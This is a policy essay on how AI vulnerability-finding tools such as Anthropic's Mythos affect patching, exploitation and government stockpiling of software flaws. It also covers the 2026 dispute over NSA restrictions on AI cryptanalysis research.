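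By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were still within the usual 90-day window for a fix, some fixes went out without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason explains less by November, because the window for those reports has passed, though new reports keep arriving and lower the percentage patched. Overload looks like the lasting problem, because much open-source software depends on a few volunteers, whereas Mozilla could put more than 100 people to work on Firefox.

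The backlog also creates a risk of theft, which governments know well. Outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of these are duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says many are real and unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Even so, the backlog is probably far larger than the collection RAND studied. Anthropic means to disclose the flaws, and most are presumably not finished exploits, but until then a thief could learn a great deal from its files.

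In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of giving details. He also rejected the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. If the sceptics are right, an agency keeping a flaw secret has more reason to worry, because more people would have a tool that could find it.

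Anthropic publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can check the details once they are released. Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger in September for the security company VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. It listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

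Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is a noticeable number, given that the ledger has only 202 fixed flaws and the programme is less than five months old. Routine repairs may have removed some of the 18 without anyone noticing a security problem, but even an accidental fix makes a flaw useless to anyone keeping it secret.

### How many reports held up in curl

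Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations, and publishes the outcomes of the reports he receives. In May 2026 a Mythos scan of curl produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl up 2026 summary* that his team accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than its rivals. But other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the bugs that were easier to find had been fixed before Mythos scanned the code.

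A larger test came in November, when Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

That is a confirmation rate of 11%, against 94% on Anthropic's dashboard, but the two rates use different standards. Anthropic's reviewers count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer will probably never fix it. Stenberg's team counts only bugs that could plausibly hurt a user, and had recently raised its standard. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real fault in the code, which is close to Anthropic's rate. The models are good at finding faults but much worse at judging which ones matter, so large totals of AI-found "vulnerabilities"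 overstate the number of flaws that an intelligence agency could use.

Even so, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 by late November. Stenberg says every report in the preceding few months had involved AI to some extent. The load became so heavy that on 26 October curl began handling low and medium reports in public, before a fix exists. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time, but he sees no other way to cope. He also describes researchers giving each newly announced flaw to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby. RAND's interviewees had described people doing the same by hand. This practice makes any secret flaw close to a published one less likely to stay secret.

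### What attackers have done

So far, attackers seem to have made little use of publicly disclosed flaws that AI helped find. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) covers 1,061 publicly catalogued flaws found by AI tools, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. For all software, VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number catalogued in the period. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported that AI-found flaws were no more or less likely to be exploited than others. Fourteen cases are too few to establish this, since the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2% (95% confidence interval). Attackers had also had little time to act on flaws published in June.

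Garrity, who did the analysis, thinks the models are for now more likely to help defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The low exploitation rate he found is good evidence for a narrower claim, that disclosing AI-found flaws has not helped attackers much. His figures leave out most of what attackers find for themselves, because a flaw counts as AI-found only if somebody can trace its discovery to an AI tool. Usually that is possible because the finder reported the flaw and said so, which criminals and spies have no reason to do.

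The evidence on whether attackers are getting faster is mixed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. This share is the closest measure of zero-day use in these data. But attackers got to the other flaws sooner. Joos's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (2026), drawing on the same research, reports that half of first attacks came within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier. Faster attacks after disclosure make slow patching riskier.

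Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, as well as the types of flaw that people find. This sounds less reassuring than VulnCheck's findings, but both could be right. Attackers could be exploiting all flaws faster, in which case the AI-found ones would show no special risk.

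There is less evidence about attackers who find flaws with AI themselves. In a case reported in May 2026, criminals had a zero-day exploit that was built with AI, which suggests that attackers can do this but doesn't show how often they do. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. VulnCheck's figures stop in June, so they don't cover this rise. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, most of these attackers were probably using AI to exploit known weaknesses rather than secret flaws.

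## The 2026 dispute over what governments should do with the flaws they hold

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws, so it isn't obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, proposed a simple model in which attackers gain at first when both sides search harder, and defenders gain later, once they have found most of the flaws. Much of the 2026 dispute over government stockpiles depends on how near that later stage is, and on whether finding a flaw leads to fixing it.

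### More searching helps attackers first

Let *N* be the number of flaws in the defender's software. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, and neither can find more than *N*. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to end up with is:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds ten, they will seldom have found the same ones, so the attacker will have about nine that the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 50, the attacker will have about 25, which is the most it can get. If each finds 90, the attacker will again have about nine.

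Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers' and defenders' finds are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that finds grow in proportion to effort until none are left. The first assumption is probably too pessimistic for defenders. People who run similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, and that overlap favours the defender, which is why Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. The second is too optimistic because programmers keep adding code, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the model to organisations that lag behind in technology, cites a forecast that AI will yield "a larger number of more complex products to defend".

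The model's most important assumption is in its definitions. The defender is everyone who wants flaws fixed, and a flaw no longer counts as a zero-day once both sides have found it. In the model, finding a flaw is therefore equivalent to fixing it immediately on every machine. In practice, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November 2026, and a patch then has to reach users.

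The formula changes if each fix reaches only a share *q* of machines. If each side finds *x* flaws, then on a typical machine the attacker can use *x* × (1 − *qx*/*N*) of the flaws it found.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if fixes reach every machine | Usable if fixes reach 80% | Usable if fixes reach 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 75 | 19 | 30 | 53 |
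| 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

If fixes reach fewer than half of machines, more searching keeps helping the attacker, however much has already been done. The table also makes the defenders' position look better than it is, because it doesn't account for what attackers can learn about other flaws from the patches.

Nobody knows *N*, so nobody can say how far along the curve the world is. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 570 flaws in July 2026, 620 in August and 972 in September. In September, Bruce Schneier predicted that the number of flaws found would keep rising as models improved, then fall as they ran out of flaws to find. He did not claim to know how high the number would go or when it would start to fall. The count could also drop because maintainers had fallen behind, so a drop would be good evidence that flaws were running out only if newer and better models also found few.

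### The case for disclosing more

In the model, flaws that a government finds itself add to the defender's total if it reports them and to the attacker's if it keeps them.

The main new argument for disclosing flaws is that other people now find them sooner. RAND and Herr's team put the chance that someone else finds a given flaw at 5.7% and about 13% a year, respectively, but those estimates predate capable AI tools. If AI raised the chance to a constant 50% a year, a hypothetical figure, somebody else would know of half the kept flaws after one year, 88% after three and 97% after five. The VEP board reviews each kept flaw once a year. To keep the risk of rediscovery between reviews at RAND's 5.7%, it would have to review each one about every 31 days.

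No one has measured the current rate. Google's Big Sleep case and the 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them suggest that it has gone up, but not by how much. The rise is probably uneven, because models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. They are likely to do worse on industrial controllers, medical devices and the custom systems of small banks, where a flaw may stay secret longer. A single rate for a whole stockpile would hide this difference, and an agency ought to worry much more about a flaw in a browser than about one in an obscure controller.

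Rediscovery also makes each disclosure more useful. A rival that has found ten of 2,000 flaws at random has a 0.5% chance of holding any particular flaw the United States reports. If AI let it find 1,000, the chance would be 50%. But a rival with 1,000 flaws would lose little if one agency disclosed a few dozen. Government disclosure therefore does the most good as part of a much larger effort to fix flaws, which companies such as Mozilla and Microsoft have begun.

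Supporters of disclosure can also argue that an agency that gives up a flaw can now replace it more cheaply by having its models look for another. This is true while defenders have missed most flaws. In the Garfinkel-Dafoe model, where *N* is the total number of flaws and *D* is the number defenders know, a searcher needs on average *N*/(*N* − *D*) finds to get one that defenders don't have. The searcher needs two finds when defenders know half of the flaws, ten when they know 90% and 100 when they know 99%. At 90%, AI would have to cut the cost of each find to a tenth to keep a usable zero-day at its original price. The argument is therefore good for now but gets weaker if the clean-up succeeds. An agency would then be more reluctant to give up the flaws it held, although the software's makers would also be more likely to find them.

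### The case for keeping some

One argument for keeping flaws is that rivals stockpile them too and won't stop just because the United States does. The United States would therefore lose intelligence by disclosing its flaws unilaterally. But this isn't evidence that secrecy protects Americans, because keeping a flaw doesn't shrink a rival's stockpile. If the rival holds the same flaw, American secrecy keeps the rival's tool working.

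A better argument for keeping flaws secret is that some machines never get patches. Telling the maker of an old hospital scanner about a flaw may do little for hospitals that cannot update it, and criminals can use the published fix to find the flaw. But the agency also loses less by disclosing, because its own targets often fail to patch too. It does lose access to the targets that patch carefully, which may be the ones it cares about most.

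AI makes the danger from patches worse. Schneier warned in September 2026 that models are good at working backwards from a patch to an exploit, so users must now install updates immediately. This gives governments a reason to time disclosures carefully, especially for products that someone must update by hand. It is a poor reason to keep a flaw for years, because someone else may report it at any time, and the patch will then come out with no warning to the agency.

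*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts a deluge of attacks on newly found flaws, but also points out that attackers can never again use the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox with Mythos. That is true for every copy of Firefox that has updated, and browsers mostly update themselves. It would be much harder to claim the same for factory controllers.

### A board built for single cases

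The VEP's procedure is designed for small numbers of flaws. If an agency's models found 10,000 a year and other agencies objected to its plans for 5% of them, the board, which normally meets once a month, would face about 42 disputes at each meeting, plus yearly reviews of every flaw it had kept. Even when nobody objected, officials would have five business days to study each flaw, and about 200 would arrive every week. No published data show that any agency is finding flaws at this rate, though Anthropic's models have produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws.

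In a September 2026 article, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue for moving beyond the VEP. They recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers about them. Case-by-case review suits that sort of problem, where a few people argue over one alarming flaw. Daniel's support for change carries some weight because he publicly defended the process in 2014.

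One possible replacement is a rule that agencies report every flaw by default, with a cap on how many they may hold and an end date for each exemption. A cap would make agencies rank the flaws they hold, which they understand better than the Treasury or the Commerce Department does. It would have to include flaws bought under nondisclosure agreements, or agencies could get around it by buying flaws on those terms.

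Mass disclosure might delay important fixes if a government sent out thousands of unchecked reports. Volunteer maintainers are already overloaded, and most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's service reported to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs. The government would need to confirm its findings first and preferably supply patches, which means paying people to do defensive work that the VEP has never required.

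### What happens if the bugs run out

Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor, thinks the defenders' success could cause a different problem. In August 2026 he argued that major software will probably run out of remotely exploitable bugs over the next two years. Ofonagoro (2026) explains in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that police and spies who cannot get past encryption have come to rely on commercial tools that use bugs to hack the phone or computer itself. Green is glad to see the bugs go, but he fears that agencies will respond by demanding that companies deliberately build backdoors for the government, and that foreign adversaries will then find ways to use them.

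The two-year forecast goes beyond the evidence. It is most plausible for the core code of phones and browsers, which changes fairly slowly and belongs to companies with large security teams. Apps change faster, and AI-written code may add flaws as quickly as AI reviewers remove them. Police often have the phone itself, so they could still attack it in other ways if remote flaws disappeared. Lawful hacking had clearly not ended by autumn 2026, when a video leaked of an employee of Magnet Forensics, which makes the GrayKey phone-unlocking tools, promoting a way round the iPhone feature that puts a phone into a more secure state after 72 hours without use. However, Schneier's comment on the leak supports Green, because Apple now knew that a flaw existed and AI would help its engineers find it.

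Green's political prediction is better supported, because governments are already asking for access. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) lists British and Australian laws that let the authorities require technical help from companies. A similar Canadian bill passed the Senate on 3 December 2026 and went back to the House of Commons. The British and Australian laws predate AI bug-hunting, so a shortage of bugs did not cause them, but such a shortage could strengthen their supporters' case. The US government sought similar access in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the Clinton administration eventually gave up. Anyone building such a system today would have to expect thousands of AI agents to examine it.

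If Green is right about the bugs, the government could not avoid a fight over backdoors for long by hoarding flaws now, because the makers would find the hoarded flaws too.

### When the weakness is in the encryption itself

Heartbleed was a mistake in a program that handled encryption, but the encryption method itself was sound. In 2026 AI companies began finding weaknesses in the methods. An encryption algorithm is safe only if breaking it requires a calculation that is too hard to carry out in practice. If somebody finds a shortcut, every program that uses the algorithm becomes weaker, even if it was written correctly. Software makers cannot fix this by correcting a mistake in their code. Everyone has to move to another algorithm, which can take years, and any messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded stay exposed.

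*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private talks since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to switch at once to post-quantum encryption, which uses newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards.

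The NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story of 6 December that relies on two anonymous sources. The agency may also seek security clearances for people who do such work at AI companies, and limits on what the companies' customers can do. The sources said all three companies had already paused their research at the agency's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

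The NSA breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, so if it got a first look at a private laboratory's finding, it could use it to read traffic that everyone else still thought safe, or warn people to change algorithms. The VEP handles the same choice for flaws the government holds. Here a private laboratory makes the discovery, and the dispute is over who decides what happens next. China's rule that companies report software flaws to the state within 48 hours raises much the same worry.

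It is also risky to assume that these weaknesses meet the NSA's old "nobody but us" test. They look like good candidates at first because using them may take enormous computing power. But two companies working separately both found weaknesses, so others might too, even if the two companies did not find the same ones.

Supporters of control can argue that there is no quick fix, so a published shortcut might help attackers for years while banks and hospitals changed their systems. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work from the companies. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The talks with the companies did lead to a public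 warning, sooner than the companies had expected, so early access has not so far meant complete secrecy.

The main objection is that other countries will carry on. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese AI is only about 90 days behind. If those estimates apply to cryptography, the pause has used up most of the American lead. Requiring clearances would also exclude the foreign experts whom American laboratories employ, and some cryptographers could lose access to their own results.

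Castro cites another reason for distrust. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence over an American standard for generating encryption keys, which the standards agency later withdrew. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security, so Altman does not speak for the whole industry.

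A pause in the research also leaves open whether the replacement algorithms are safe. Several of the post-quantum standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's research has raised questions about the safety margins of some lattice methods. If the standards have a weakness, users need to know before they finish switching to them. This is a strong argument against a long halt to the research, but not against giving the NSA a few weeks' notice before publication.

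The stakes depend partly on how good AI becomes at breaking codes. Green has suggested that it could far outperform people against all the main kinds of cipher. Schneier's reply in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026) is more optimistic, because cryptographers tend to build in large safety margins. A first-look rule would give the NSA few secrets worth keeping if Schneier is right, but if Green is right, the agency would gain a great deal from keeping them and the public would have more need to know.
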